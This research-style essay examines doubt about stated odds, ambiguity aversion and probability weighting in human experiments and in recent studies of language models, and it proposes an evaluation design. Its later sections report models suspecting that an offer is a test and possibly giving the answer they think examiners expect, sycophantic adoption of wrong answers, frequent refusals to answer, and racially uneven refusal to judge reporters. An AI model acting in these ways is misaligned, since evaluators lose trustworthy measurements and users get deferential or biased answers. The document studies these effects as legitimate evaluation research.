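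Stating odds in words also makes them imprecise. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) had 200 people in the UK each draw one of ten lottery tickets, with a winning prize of £2, and name a selling price for it. Some participants read that a win was "likely", for example, and others that its chance was 75%. People asked less for their tickets when the odds were in words, but only at medium and high likelihoods. The difference persisted among those who translated the words into the intended numbers, so it doesn't come only from misunderstanding.

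Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the remaining difference to ambiguity aversion. A person who translates "likely" as 75% may still be unsure that the sender meant 75%, and so have reason to move towards a less favourable figure. The numbers in the comparison group could also be doubted, because ten tickets cannot include exactly 1%, 25%, 75% or 99% winners. But the pattern across likelihoods fits other research. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti note that people often seek ambiguity when the chance of winning is low. Replacing definite odds with uncertain ones thus tends to lower the price of likely wins but not the price of long shots, which may even rise. The credibility formula predicts this pattern when r lies somewhere in the middle.

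### Insurance that may not pay

In *Probabilistic Insurance* (1997), Peter Wakker, Richard Thaler and Amos Tversky report surveys in which people typically wanted more than 20% off the premium to compensate for a 1% risk that the insurer would not pay a claim. Under plausible assumptions, expected utility justifies a cut of only about 1%.

Probability weighting can explain the larger figure. If the chance of a loss is 1%, a policy with a 1% default risk leaves a 0.01% chance of an uncovered loss. The Prelec curve with an exponent of 0.62 gives the 1% chance a weight of 0.076 and the 0.01% chance a weight of 0.019. If utility is linear and the same curve applies to losses, the remaining risk is a quarter as bad as the original one, so the buyer wants 25% off the premium.

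Doubt about the stated 1% default risk can also explain the 20% discount. A buyer with linear utility and no weighting function wants a discount equal to the default risk they believe in, so they must believe the risk is 20%. If buyers would otherwise expect half of all claims to go unpaid, the stated 1% must have a credibility of about 0.6 to produce that belief. They must also trust the ordinary policy to pay every time. That combination is not absurd, since an insurer that advertises a risk of not paying draws attention to a danger that buyers may not have considered. Viscusi's theory makes a similar distinction by assuming that people take stated certainties at face value.

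Wakker, Thaler and Tversky prefer the explanation based on probability weighting, but survey answers about a hypothetical insurer cannot rule out that people doubted the stated 1% risk of not being paid. The answers do show how strongly people may react to the difference between a guarantee and a small stated risk. An experiment could test for doubt by using a visible random device to decide whether the insurer pays. If people still wanted 20% off the premium, doubt about the stated 1% would be a poor explanation.

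### Described and experienced odds

People can also learn odds by sampling. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between gambles. Half read the odds, and half drew as many sample payoffs as they wished. When the choice was between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. The students who sampled seemed to give too little weight to the rarer outcome, the reverse of the usual probability weighting curve.

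Small samples explain much of this. The typical student drew about 15 times in total, seven or eight times per option. About a fifth of people who draw seven times from the gamble never see the zero payoff. They may believe what they have seen and still be wrong about the odds. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues covered more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. It found that sampling error was the largest cause of the gap between description and experience, but that a gap remained without it.

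Aydogan (2017), in *Decisions from Experience and from Description*, proposes a two-stage model to account for the gap. In this model, people first combine what they have seen with a prior belief, then apply a weighting function specific to experienced uncertainty. The first stage works much like the credibility formula, with the number of observations in place of trust in an informant. Someone who has seen the same payoff in every draw may still think a different one is possible. The model therefore predicts that people's beliefs about the probability of rare outcomes will exceed the observed frequencies, although people who sample little may never observe those outcomes.

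Andreas Glöckner and colleagues reported results in 2016 that fit this prediction. After allowing for sampling bias, they found that people distinguished less well between probabilities, and overweighted small ones more, when they had to infer the odds from experience than when they were told them. Both effects make the usual probability weighting curve more pronounced.

Aydogan's thesis describes an experiment, run with Yu Gao, in which participants drew every item from a finite set without replacement. They therefore saw the exact odds, which removed both sampling error and uncertainty about them. The experimenters measured utility first, to avoid mistaking its curvature for probability weighting. The version published in 2020 reports that complete sampling weakened the inverse S but did not reverse it. Part of the change could reflect greater trust in odds that participants had checked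 for themselves, but the inverse S that remained is hard to attribute to disbelief in the odds.

### How much of the human curve doubt could explain

If utility is linear and only doubt about the stated odds affects prices, the median prices that students gave Tversky and Kahneman for a 5% and a 95% chance of $100 imply a credibility of 0.71 and a 36% chance of winning if the stated odds are false. These values predict prices of $46 for a 50% chance and $64 for a 75% chance, but the students' median prices were $36 and $52. Doubt alone could explain all of the prices only if credibility varied with the stated probability.

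Gambles with visible odds show how much of the curve remains when people have little reason to doubt those odds. In the simple bets of Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido's experiment, students saw the balls on a screen, and anyone who played a bet for money drew from a real urn. Their mean price for a one-in-twelve chance of €50 was still €9.91, more than twice the average payoff. For eleven chances in twelve, it was €37.74, about €8 below the average payoff. The medians, which erratic answers affect less, were closer to the average payoffs, at €5.50 and €40.50.

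The slope of those medians is 0.84, compared with 0.71 for Tversky and Kahneman's, so the shortfall from a slope of 1 is 0.16 with visible balls and 0.29 with stated percentages. The experiments on source functions found a similar difference in insensitivity, with 0.19 for an urn with known contents and 0.30 for stated chances. If doubt about stated odds explained these differences entirely, it would account for about two fifths of people's insensitivity to those odds. That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because the experiments used different participants, prizes and methods, and because balls are easier to picture than percentages.

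Several results count against a larger role for doubt. The inverse S remained after complete sampling, and compound lotteries flattened the curve even though participants could work out every probability. Oprea's mirrors produced much the same pattern with no chance involved, although confusion about the task may explain some of that. Doubt could better explain each result if participants distrusted the whole experiment, but then they should have priced likely wins higher once they could check the odds and draw the balls themselves. In the visible-urn experiment, the median student still priced a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning more than €5 below its average payoff.

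## How AI agents treat unknown odds and doubtful informants

Language models cannot inspect an urn themselves, but researchers can vary how much information about the odds they include in a prompt and whom they name as the source.

### Known and unknown urns

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models on known and unknown odds. For known odds, the models chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a stated chance between 30% and 70%. The gamble's average payoff was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. When allowed to reason first, Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble at the point where its average payoff equaled the sure amount. The model's fitted Prelec probability-weighting curve was nearly straight.

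The sharp switch is evidence against much doubt about these odds. The earlier doubting agent, with c = 0.8 and r = 0.5, treats 30% as 34% and 70% as 66%. It would accept a 30% gamble whose expected value at the stated odds is 10% below the sure amount, and reject a 70% gamble whose expected value is 5% above it, so its switch would look gradual in the pooled results. The gambles don't include probabilities near 0% or 100%, where the usual human probability-weighting curve bends most.

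In the test of unknown odds, the models chose between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the prompt didn't give the ratio in the other. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the prize. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio almost every time, at all prize sizes. Tak and colleagues call this far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show. One version of Olmo3-7B looked neutral, but it was largely choosing by the order of the options.

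A rate close to 100% shows how regularly a model prefers the known urn, but not how much the model would give up for it. An agent takes the known urn every time whether it puts the chance of red in the unknown urn at 49% or at 10%. Tak and colleagues also had each model produce its most probable output instead of sampling, so even a slight preference could produce a rate close to 100%.

The choice doesn't establish ambiguity aversion either, because the bet always paid on red. The table shows how four agents would choose if an experimenter also offered a bet on black, or replaced one red ball in the known urn with a black one.

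| What the agent thinks | Bet on red | Bet on black | Bet on red, known urn has 24 red balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unknown urn is 40% red | Known urn | Unknown urn | Known urn |
| Either colour in the unknown urn is worth a known 40% chance | Known urn | Known urn | Known urn |
| The organiser has stocked the unknown urn against its bet | Known urn | Known urn | Known urn |
| The urns are equally good, and it breaks ties towards known odds | Known urn | Known urn | Unknown urn |

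Tak and colleagues offered only the bet in the first column, where all four agents choose alike. The first agent is pessimistic about red, and expected utility can describe its choices. Only the second is averse to ambiguity. A model that calculates average payoffs may well be the tie-breaker. If it treats the colours as equally likely, it gets the same figure for both urns, and the prompt requires it to choose exactly one.

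*From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner, 2026) describes another interpretation, from the philosopher Isaac Levi. An agent may have no ranking of the two bets, and a forced choice then reveals how it picks between options it cannot compare. Removing one red ball from the known urn need not change that choice, so the agent could be mistaken for an ambiguity-averse one in every column.

In Helzner's study, GPT-4o and a Claude model each made 1,500 choices among 30 urn gambles. The prompts stated every ball count for some urns, limits on the counts for others, and the count of a single colour for the rest. Helzner estimated how strongly the choices followed differences in expected utility. Helzner warns that this does not test ambiguity aversion, because the fitted model assigns one exact probability to every event.

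An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, at least 15 are black and at least 15 are yellow, so the chance of drawing black could be anything from one sixth to one half. An agent that always assumes one sixth will pass up bets that would have the highest expected utility if the chance were one third. If the model fitted to its choices assumes one third, this consistent caution could lead to a low estimate of the agent's sensitivity to expected utility.

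Ellsberg's problem is also hard to classify as a question about preferences or about beliefs, since the usual choice could come from either. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models sixteen questions from a line of research that they trace to Ellsberg. On the six questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human answer on four of them and the older Claude 2 on one. On the ten questions about beliefs, larger and newer models were more often correct, with Gemini 1.5 Pro right on all ten and its predecessor on two. These models are now old, and because Ellsberg's problem could belong to either group, the results give no clear prediction for it. A model may also have learned from textbooks that people choose the known urn.

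Tak and colleagues' experiments with emotion show that a prompt can easily change a model's weighting curve without changing the odds. When they told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, and the fitted weights were low even for high stated chances. In their written reasoning, the models generally treated the emotion as part of a role the user had asked for. A curve fitted to such choices therefore describes how a model plays a role, rather than its risk attitude or its doubt about the odds.

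### How many observations a stated rate is worth

Two agents can both believe a coin has a 50% chance of heads but hold that belief with very different firmness. If one has seen one head in two tosses and the other has seen 20 in 40, ten more heads in a row should raise the first agent's estimate to 86% and the second's to 60%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use this difference in updating to measure how firmly language models hold a belief. In their terms, a belief's content is the current prediction, and its weight is the number of new observations the belief is worth.

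To measure the weight, they give a model information that implies a proportion π of heads, add m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and ask for its prediction. Over many combinations they fit

prediction = constant + a·π + S·κ, and then calculate w = m·a/S.

Here a is the remaining influence of the old information and S is the influence of the new tosses. An ideal observer that starts with no view about the coin and sees n old tosses, then m new ones, has a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2), so w = n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78, S is 0.195 and w is 64. A tendency to squeeze all answers towards the middle reduces a and S by the same factor, so it cancels out of w. Viscusi's theory measures trust in stated odds in the same unit, but there the value is assumed or fitted.

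Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. A list of 64 tosses and a summary of its counts contain the same evidence, but when the models answered without reasoning, they gave the list as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses and the summary as much as 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote out the counts and gave both forms as much weight as 58 to 67 new tosses. Among proprietary models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms the weight of close to 64 new tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

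For odds from an informant, the prompt said that a source put the probability of heads at some figure s, and that the source's earlier reports had proved accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. Li and colleagues compare the answers with those of an observer who thinks the source is right with probability c and otherwise uninformative. Before any tosses, this observer predicts

c·s + (1 − c)·½,

which is the credibility formula with r at one half. After k heads in m tosses, the credibility becomes

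c′ = c·L / (c·L + (1 − c)·B),

where L = s^k·(1 − s)^(m − k) is the probability of that sequence of tosses if the source is right, and B = k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)! is its average probability if every rate is equally likely. The table applies this to a source that puts the chance of heads at 75%.

| Source's stated accuracy | Prediction before any tosses | After 12 heads in 16 | After 4 heads in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
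| 95% | 74% | 75% (c′ = 0.99) | 28% (c′ = 0.01) |
| 55% | 64% | 75% (c′ = 0.82) | 28% (c′ below 0.01) |

The observer discounts the weak source immediately and abandons either source once the tosses contradict it. Li and colleagues checked for both responses in the six models they ran locally. In the next table, the first pair of figures shows how closely the model's estimate followed the stated rate, where 1 means that the estimate changed by as much as the rate did. The second pair shows the share of that influence that remained after sixteen new tosses. Each pair lists the 95% source first.

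| Model | Discounts the 55% source at once | Drops it when the tosses contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | No |
| Qwen3-8B | No | Yes (0.77 and 0.30) |
| Gemma-3-12B | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes (0.99 and 0.82) | Yes (0.83 and 0.45) |
| Gemma-3-27B | No (1.00 and 1.00) | Slightly (0.88 and 0.74) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes (0.88 and 0.74) | Keeps about 0.3 of either |

Only Qwen3-32B both discounts the weaker source and moves away from a source's stated rate when the evidence disagrees. Its adjustments are still far smaller than the formula requires. Under the formula, its estimate should follow the rate stated by the 55% source with a slope of 0.55. The prompt did not define an accurate report of a probability, and if an inaccurate report gives the opposite rate (25% instead of 75%), the slope should be only 0.10. By the same formula, an ideal observer would keep less than a tenth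 of either rate's influence after these tosses, but Qwen3-32B kept 45% for the weak source and 83% for the strong one.

The measured trust also depended on the wording of the question. When Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, Qwen3-32B gave the stated rate as much weight as 77 observations. When they asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, the weight was 5.5. For Gemma-3-27B, the weight fell from 95 to 6. An ideal observer would derive both answers from the same belief, so the wording would not change the weight.

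The smallest models sometimes repeated a source's stated rate without using it in their predictions. When asked for an estimate, Llama-3.1-8B gave almost exactly the stated rate (slope 0.99). But the probabilities it assigned to heads and tails as the next item in the sequence hardly responded to that rate (0.01), although they did follow a list of 64 tosses (0.74).

### A reporter nobody can check

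The coin experiment's prompt stated the source's accuracy, but the prompt in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) did not. The game has two urns of chips, one mostly red and the other mostly blue in the same proportion. The model sees a chip from the chosen urn and gets a hedged report from another participant about a chip they drew, such as "My chip this round came up red, for what it's worth". These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this and has to state a reliability t for the participant before judging which urn was chosen.

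Suppose the chosen urn is equally likely to be either, and the red urn is 70% red. A red report with reliability t then puts the chance of the red urn at

0.7·t + 0.3·(1 − t) = (2t − 1)·0.7 + (2 − 2t)·½.

This is the credibility formula with c = 2t − 1 and r = 0.5. When t is the true reliability of 0.8, c is 0.6 and the chance is 62%. When t is 0.5, c is zero and the report has no effect. Arnold and colleagues count an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the reporter.

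The study included 6,600 sessions with ten combinations of model and reasoning effort. The table shows each model at its lowest tested effort, except Claude Fable 5.1, which refused to answer 54% of the time.

| Model | Declined (t = 0.5) | Full trust (t = 1) | Any other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31% | 6% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39% | 59% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 1% | 27% |
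| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 1% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 7% | 93% |

Terra's average reliability is about 0.80, the correct value, but almost no session produced a figure near it. The model either believed the reporter completely or ignored the report. At most 1.4% of answers in any combination fell between 0.5 and 0.6, so ignoring the report is a separate response rather than the end of a gradual discount. Averages hide this pattern, because an agent that accepted stated odds completely in six runs out of ten and disregarded them in the other four would have similar mean prices to an agent with a steady credibility of 0.6.

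Features of the game, such as the make-up of the urns, explained only 1.7% of the variation in whether models declined to assess a reporter, after allowing for how the prompt described the reporter. Even a mention that the reporter was left-handed tended to raise the rate, and race could matter much more. With high reasoning effort, Luna declined to assess 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it did assess them, it trusted Black reporters slightly more (0.85 against 0.81), but its average trust in Black reporters over all sessions was lower (0.69 against 0.78). Arnold and colleagues suggest this happens because models are trained not to use protected attributes, and some comply by setting aside the whole report.

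The models' explanations are a poor guide to the numbers they give. Luna wrote that it had no independent information about a reporter's honesty and chose 0.5. Opus 5 also wrote that it had no track record for a reporter, but it saw no reason to discount their word and chose 0.9.

### Warnings and scores

A warning about reporters' accuracy mainly made Luna decline to assess more of them. Arnold and colleagues added the sentence "Their reports are not always accurate" to the prompt. When the model still assessed the reporter, its average trust fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. But the share of reporters it declined to assess rose from 34% to 72% for those described as Black and from 13% to 37% for those described as white. Telling it to treat the description as irrelevant had a similar effect: it declined to assess 63% to 93% of reporters in every group, including those without a description.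 A researcher who uses a warning to lower credibility slightly may therefore reduce it to zero in many runs and barely change it in the rest.

In longer sessions, the same reporter gave a new report in each of twelve rounds, and some prompts told the model it would be scored on the reliability it stated. The score was 1 − (t − z)², where t is the stated reliability and z is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. If the reporter is truthful 80% of the time, stating 0.8 scores 0.84 a round on average, while stating 0.5 always scores 0.75.

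Without scoring, Luna at low effort stated about 0.81. When it knew that it would be scored but never learned which reports were true, it declined 97% to 100% of reporters in the first round and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. This lowered its score by about 0.09 a round. Stating 0.5 has two possible explanations, both familiar from the ambiguity models. An agent that guards against the worst case would state 0.5 if it thought the reliability could be above or below one half, because that answer guarantees its score. A Bayesian with beliefs spread evenly around one half would also state 0.5, even without ambiguity aversion.

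Other models reacted differently to scoring without feedback. Sonnet 5 declined 73% to 97% of reporters and Terra declined 60% to 87%, while Haiku 4.5 declined fewer than it did without scoring. Opus 5's behavior did not change.

Feedback worked much better. When Luna could see after each round whether the report had been true, its stated estimate of the reporter's reliability rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Its updates followed Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary true report and one imaginary false one to the record. After eleven reports, 80% of them true, this rule gives (8.8 + 1)/13, or 0.75. Sonnet 5 and Terra also gave low estimates at first and raised them with feedback. Opus 5 began at 0.90 for the Black reporter and 0.82 for the white one, and adjusted both estimates to the record. In four of the five models that played all twelve rounds with feedback, the racial gap was below 0.02 by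 the end. These agents can evidently learn an informant's reliability from checked outcomes, but few prompts that state odds include such outcomes.

### Hearsay, track records and reputation

A prompt can raise doubt about a fact without mentioning reliability. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a statement was, then added a sentence that should make it more or less likely. For example, wet ground is weaker evidence of rain if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Half the prompts introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and half with "Someone said that".

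Across 15 combinations of model and settings, the first wording moved estimates in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. The second wording moved them 2 to 9 points less in 13 combinations, with no clear difference in the other two. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement fell from 25.3 points to 19.9. If the model fully accepts what it has "learned", the ratio of these two figures implies that it gives what someone said a credibility of about 0.79.

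However, a single credibility value doesn't describe the result well. It should shrink upward and downward movements by the same proportion, but GPT-6.1 Sol kept 90% of its upward movement and only 67% of its downward movement. Partial trust also cannot reverse a movement, yet the share of estimates that moved the wrong way rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. Some of these reversals may be noise. In others, the model may have inferred something from someone's choice to mention the information.

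Stated track records have clearer effects. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, along with a source that endorsed a wrong answer. The prompt stated the percentage of earlier questions the source had answered correctly. The higher this percentage, the more often the models adopted the wrong answer. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

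The models differed widely in how much they deferred. In a comparison that included both correct and incorrect suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. For a source the prompt described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Instructions meant to reduce deference to users also reduced deference to reliable sources. An agent that resists a user's false claims may therefore resist a well-supported probability just as much.

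A source's reputation need not match its reliability. Jhang summarises two other 2026 studies of how models judge sources. Schuster and colleagues found that when documents conflict, models prefer institutions to individuals and social media, but that the preference reverses when the prompt repeats the less credible claim several times. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models distinguish reliable from unreliable sources at close to chance, and depend about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. If the same holds for gambles, an agent could give a popular source a higher c than a more reliable but less popular one.

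### Stated beliefs and choices between gambles

Evidence about unknown odds comes mainly from choices between gambles, while evidence about informants comes almost entirely from statements. Li, Arnold and Jhang and their colleagues recorded probabilities that models stated or assigned to a next word. Shapira and colleagues recorded answers to factual questions, and Schuster and colleagues recorded the probabilities of answer options. None of these experiments had an agent bet using odds an informant supplied, so they don't measure how much the agent would trust those odds when making a choice.

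Stated credibility could still be a useful approximation. In nine of Arnold and colleagues' ten combinations, the model's final judgment about the urn followed almost exactly from the reliability it had stated, so the statement did affect its later reasoning. Li and colleagues also cite work by Smolin and Wilder, who found that a single underlying degree of belief predicts the outputs of strong models. But they also cite Mondal and colleagues, whose models answered questions about stated probabilities correctly but ignored those probabilities when completing text. Llama-3.1-8B did much the same with the coin. The link between statement and choice is probably stronger in capable models, but it may not hold for a given agent.

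### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may doubt that an offer is real. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30 and printed its reasoning. The model wrote that an AI cannot receive money and that the user might be testing whether it recognised this. The reasoning ended with a decision to respond "Indifferent", but the answer printed directly after it is B, the $30. When Tak and colleagues steered the same model towards anger by altering its internal activations, its reasoning included the possibility that the $30 was a trap. These few examples from one small model show that a model may treat even a trivial offer as a test, but they cannot show how common such reasoning is or whether it affects choices.

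An agent that maximises expected utility and values only money makes the same choices when it doubts every payment equally, but this doubt can change its choices if it also values giving the answer it thinks the examiner wants.

Suppose an agent with linear utility chooses between a 95% chance of 100 and a sure 86. The gamble is worth 9 more on average. The agent thinks the examiner expects the cautious choice, and giving the expected answer is worth 0.5 to it. If it is sure the money is real, it takes the gamble. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance of payment, the gamble's advantage shrinks to 0.09, so it takes the sure 86. That choice reflects its guess about what the examiner expects and is almost no evidence of its attitude to risk.

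This could account for both of Tak and colleagues' main results with money, and nothing in the choices rules it out. The expected answer to a plain gamble is probably the option with the higher average payoff, and to Ellsberg's problem it may be the known urn. An agent that only gave the expected answers would produce a nearly straight weighting curve and an almost universal preference for known odds, without having any attitude to risk or ambiguity.

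An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also change how credible it finds the stated odds. The odds in a textbook exercise are true by assumption, so an agent that thinks it is solving one should set c close to 1, even if it would doubt the same figure in a sales pitch. An agent that expects a trick question might instead set c low.

The best experimental evidence on how evaluation affects models comes from prompts that announce it. Telling models they would be scored made GPT-5.6 Luna stop trusting nearly every reporter and made Claude Haiku 4.5 stop trusting fewer of them. It also made Claude Fable 5.1 stop refusing altogether. Shapira and colleagues found little difference between telling models that the user would see their answers and telling them that only a private grader would. Both versions promised a score for correctness, so the comparison shows that the audience mattered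 little but does not test whether being assessed mattered.

Models may also infer from the payoffs what a test is about. For example, agents in the Rethink Priorities benchmark became more cautious with a person's money, possibly because they concluded that the examiner was testing whether they would be careful with it.

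## An evaluation that separates risk attitude from doubt

If an agent pays 86 for a stated 95% chance of 100, the most direct way to find out why is to offer the gamble again with odds it can check. If it still pays 86, it either gives a low weight to a probability it accepts or makes errors in valuing the gamble. If it now pays 95, the problem was the stated odds. The agent may have disbelieved them, disliked their vagueness or suspected the organiser, and distinguishing between these explanations requires further test conditions.

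Nobody appears to have run a full evaluation of this kind on AI agents, but several studies contain parts of it. Li and colleagues come closest. They varied an informant's stated accuracy and then added new evidence, but asked only for predictions and offered no gambles. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts and estimated their risk aversion from the chances of success they reported for themselves. This method uses the agent's own odds instead of stated ones, but assumes the agent acts on the odds it reports.

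Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested that assumption in screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave the same model 16 questions and decisions and inferred a single degree of belief from some of its answers. In the most capable models, this number explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers not used to infer it. It is therefore reasonable to look for a belief behind an agent's bets, at least in strong models.

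The design below is a proposal and has not yet been tested on any agent. Its predictions come from the formulas for each type of agent.

### One gamble, five sources

An urn holds 100 balls, and the agent wins 100 if it draws a winning one. The stated chance is 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100%. The prize stays the same, and only the source of the odds changes:

- a draw that the agent can verify
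- an informant who counted the winning balls correctly in 19 of the last 20 urns
- an informant who was right about 16 of the last 20
- an informant who was right about 12 of the last 20
- no named source, as in Wang and colleagues' prompts, which simply state a percentage.

The prompts without a source matter most because published studies usually use this kind. The other four provide a scale for measuring how credible the agent finds odds stated without a source.

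A count is right if it equals the number of winning balls in the urn. This definition settles a question that Li and colleagues' prompts left open. The experimenter should actually run the 20 earlier urns, so that no prompt contains a false record. Showing the agent a record is also better than giving it a warning, because a warning can make it ignore the informant altogether. By Laplace's rule, the informant with 16 correct counts out of 20 would have a credibility of 17/22, or 0.77. Even 20 correct counts would give only 0.95, so a good record cannot make the agent fully accept the stated odds.

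A variant adds a sentence to the prompt giving the number of winning balls in the urns when the informant was wrong. This number is always 20 in one version and always 80 in the other. Only an agent that doubts the stated odds should pay more in the second version. The added sentence also removes much of the ambiguity, because the agent no longer has to guess what the true odds would be if the stated ones were wrong.

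An informant with a known error rate turns the bet into a compound lottery, and people often pay less for a compound lottery than for a single draw with the same odds, even when they can check every stage. The evaluation therefore needs a compound lottery that the agent can verify. This lottery has an 80% chance of drawing from an urn with 95 winning balls out of 100 and a 20% chance of drawing from an urn with 50 out of 100, so the overall chance of winning is 86%. If the agent pays less for this lottery than for a single draw with a verified 86% chance, it dislikes or mishandles the extra stage. Only a further drop in what it pays when an informant replaces the first draw is evidence of extra doubt.

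To find each price, the experimenter offers the gamble against one sure amount at a time, in a fresh prompt, and reverses the order of the options half the time. Each choice halves the remaining interval, so seven choices narrow a price between 0 and 100 to within one unit. Five sources, seven probabilities, bets on both sides and ten wordings give 700 prices per agent. That takes 4,900 choices, a little over half as many as Wang and colleagues collected from each model.

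### A draw the agent can verify

An agent that can run code can check a draw by using what cryptographers call a commitment:

1. The organiser picks a number from 0 to 99, adds a long random string, and publishes a fingerprint computed from the two. In practice it cannot change the number later without the fingerprint failing to match.
2. The agent generates its own random number from 0 to 99.
3. The organiser reveals its number and string, and the agent checks them against the fingerprint.
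4. They add the two numbers and keep the last two digits of the sum. In a 95% gamble, the agent wins if the result is below 95.

If the agent's number is random, every result from 0 to 99 is equally likely, whatever number the organiser picked. The agent can therefore accept the 95% without trusting the organiser. It reads these rules before it names its price.

Letting the agent watch many simulated draws is a weaker check. After 1,000 draws, an observed frequency of 5% still has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Ge and colleagues also found that models choose differently when they learn odds from payoff histories.

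Verification may not convince a sufficiently suspicious agent, because the experimenter usually controls the computer on which the agent's code runs. The agent can also accept the draw and still doubt that anyone will pay. The same payer should therefore provide the sure amounts and the winnings, so that this doubt applies equally to both. The doubt then doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility, but it can still hide an agent's probability weighting. Real payments to a charity would be more believable, although the agent might then choose what it thinks the charity would prefer.

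### Certainties and riskless mirrors

A weighting function w cannot distort stated odds of 0% and 100%, because w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1 by definition. An agent that accepts these odds should therefore pay exactly 0 and 100, while the doubting agent with c = 0.8 and r = 0.5 pays 10 and 90. These prices are easy to collect, but they are informative only when they differ from 0 and 100, because an agent may take a stated certainty as a rule of the game and still doubt a stated 95%, as Viscusi's theory assumes people do.

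In the riskless mirror of the 95% gamble, 95 of 100 boxes contain 100 and the rest are empty, so the correct price is 95 whatever the agent's risk attitude. The evaluation uses two versions of this mirror. In one, the agent can open the boxes with its own code, and any price other than 95 is an error. In the other, it must rely on what the informant says the boxes contain, and the doubting agent pays 86.

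### Choosing the winning side

When the stated odds are 50%, the experimenter can remove the reason for strategic suspicion by publishing a fingerprint of the urn's contents and then letting the agent choose its colour. An agent that paid 40 to bet on a fixed colour because it suspected the organiser should now pay 50.

Letting the agent choose its colour protects less against a rigged urn when the reported odds are uneven. If the informant reports 95 red balls, the organiser can predict that the agent will choose red. The agent should then use its own random number to pick a colour after the urn is sealed. The organiser cannot stock the urn against both colours, so the probabilities the agent assigns to them should add up to 100%.

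An ambiguity-averse agent can also benefit from choosing late. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) notes that the literature links ambiguity aversion to a preference for randomising after the uncertain state is settled, because this evens out the payoffs across states. An agent that privately tosses a coin to choose its colour may therefore pay 50 and look as if it had only been suspicious. Asking for the price after the agent has named its colour makes this less likely, since the coin toss can no longer even out its payoffs.

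### Complementary bets and three-event sets

The verified draw also provides the known odds needed to measure matching probabilities. If an agent's matching probabilities for an event and its complement sum to less than 100%, that suggests ambiguity aversion or suspicion.

Schmidt tests the same thing without adding up any answers, by offering a choice among three tickets: a bet on an event, a bet on its complement, and a mixed ticket that pays with the same probability either way. With q at 34%, as in the earlier example, an agent that believes the event's stated probability of 70% has overall chances of winning of 23.8%, 19.8% and 22.4%, so it takes the first ticket. A weighting function changes how much these chances are worth to the agent but not their order. Ambiguity aversion can make the mixed ticket the only best choice, but Schmidt shows that a weighting function never can, whatever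 q is.

With sets of three events, the experimenter can calculate the indices a (insensitivity) and b (ambiguity aversion). Random answers raise a and leave b at zero. An alpha-maxmin agent that weights the worst and best cases equally gets the same result, but its answers should be stable across repetitions.

### New evidence

After pricing the bet, the agent draws ten balls from the urn, putting each one back, and then prices the bet again. Suppose the informant said 95% and all ten balls win. A doubting agent that initially gave the informant a credibility of c = 0.8, and considers every chance of winning equally likely if the informant is wrong, raises c to 0.96 and its price from 86 to 95. If nine balls win, its price rises to 94. An agent that already accepted the 95% has nothing to revise, so its price should not change.

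Contradicting evidence is less useful. If only five of the ten balls win, the doubting agent lowers its price to 50, but an agent that had given the odds a credibility of 0.99 would lower its price almost as far, to 53. Nearly any agent should abandon odds that the draws contradict so strongly, so the new price is a poor measure of how much the agent doubted them at the start.

### What each explanation predicts

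The table gives the predictions for five agents with linear utility. The first weights probabilities by Prelec's curve with an exponent of 0.62. The next three give the informant a credibility of 0.8 and differ in what they assume if the informant is wrong. The doubting agent puts the chance of winning at one half, the ambiguity-averse agent assumes the worst case, and the suspicious agent expects that the organiser has made it lose. The noisy agent answers at random one time in five, so its figures are averages.

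| Condition | Weighting | Doubt | Ambiguity aversion | Suspicion | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% bet, credibility 0.8 | 85 | 86 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
| Same bet, credibility 0.6 | 85 | 77 | 57 | 57 | 86 |
| Same bet, verified draw | 85 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 86 |
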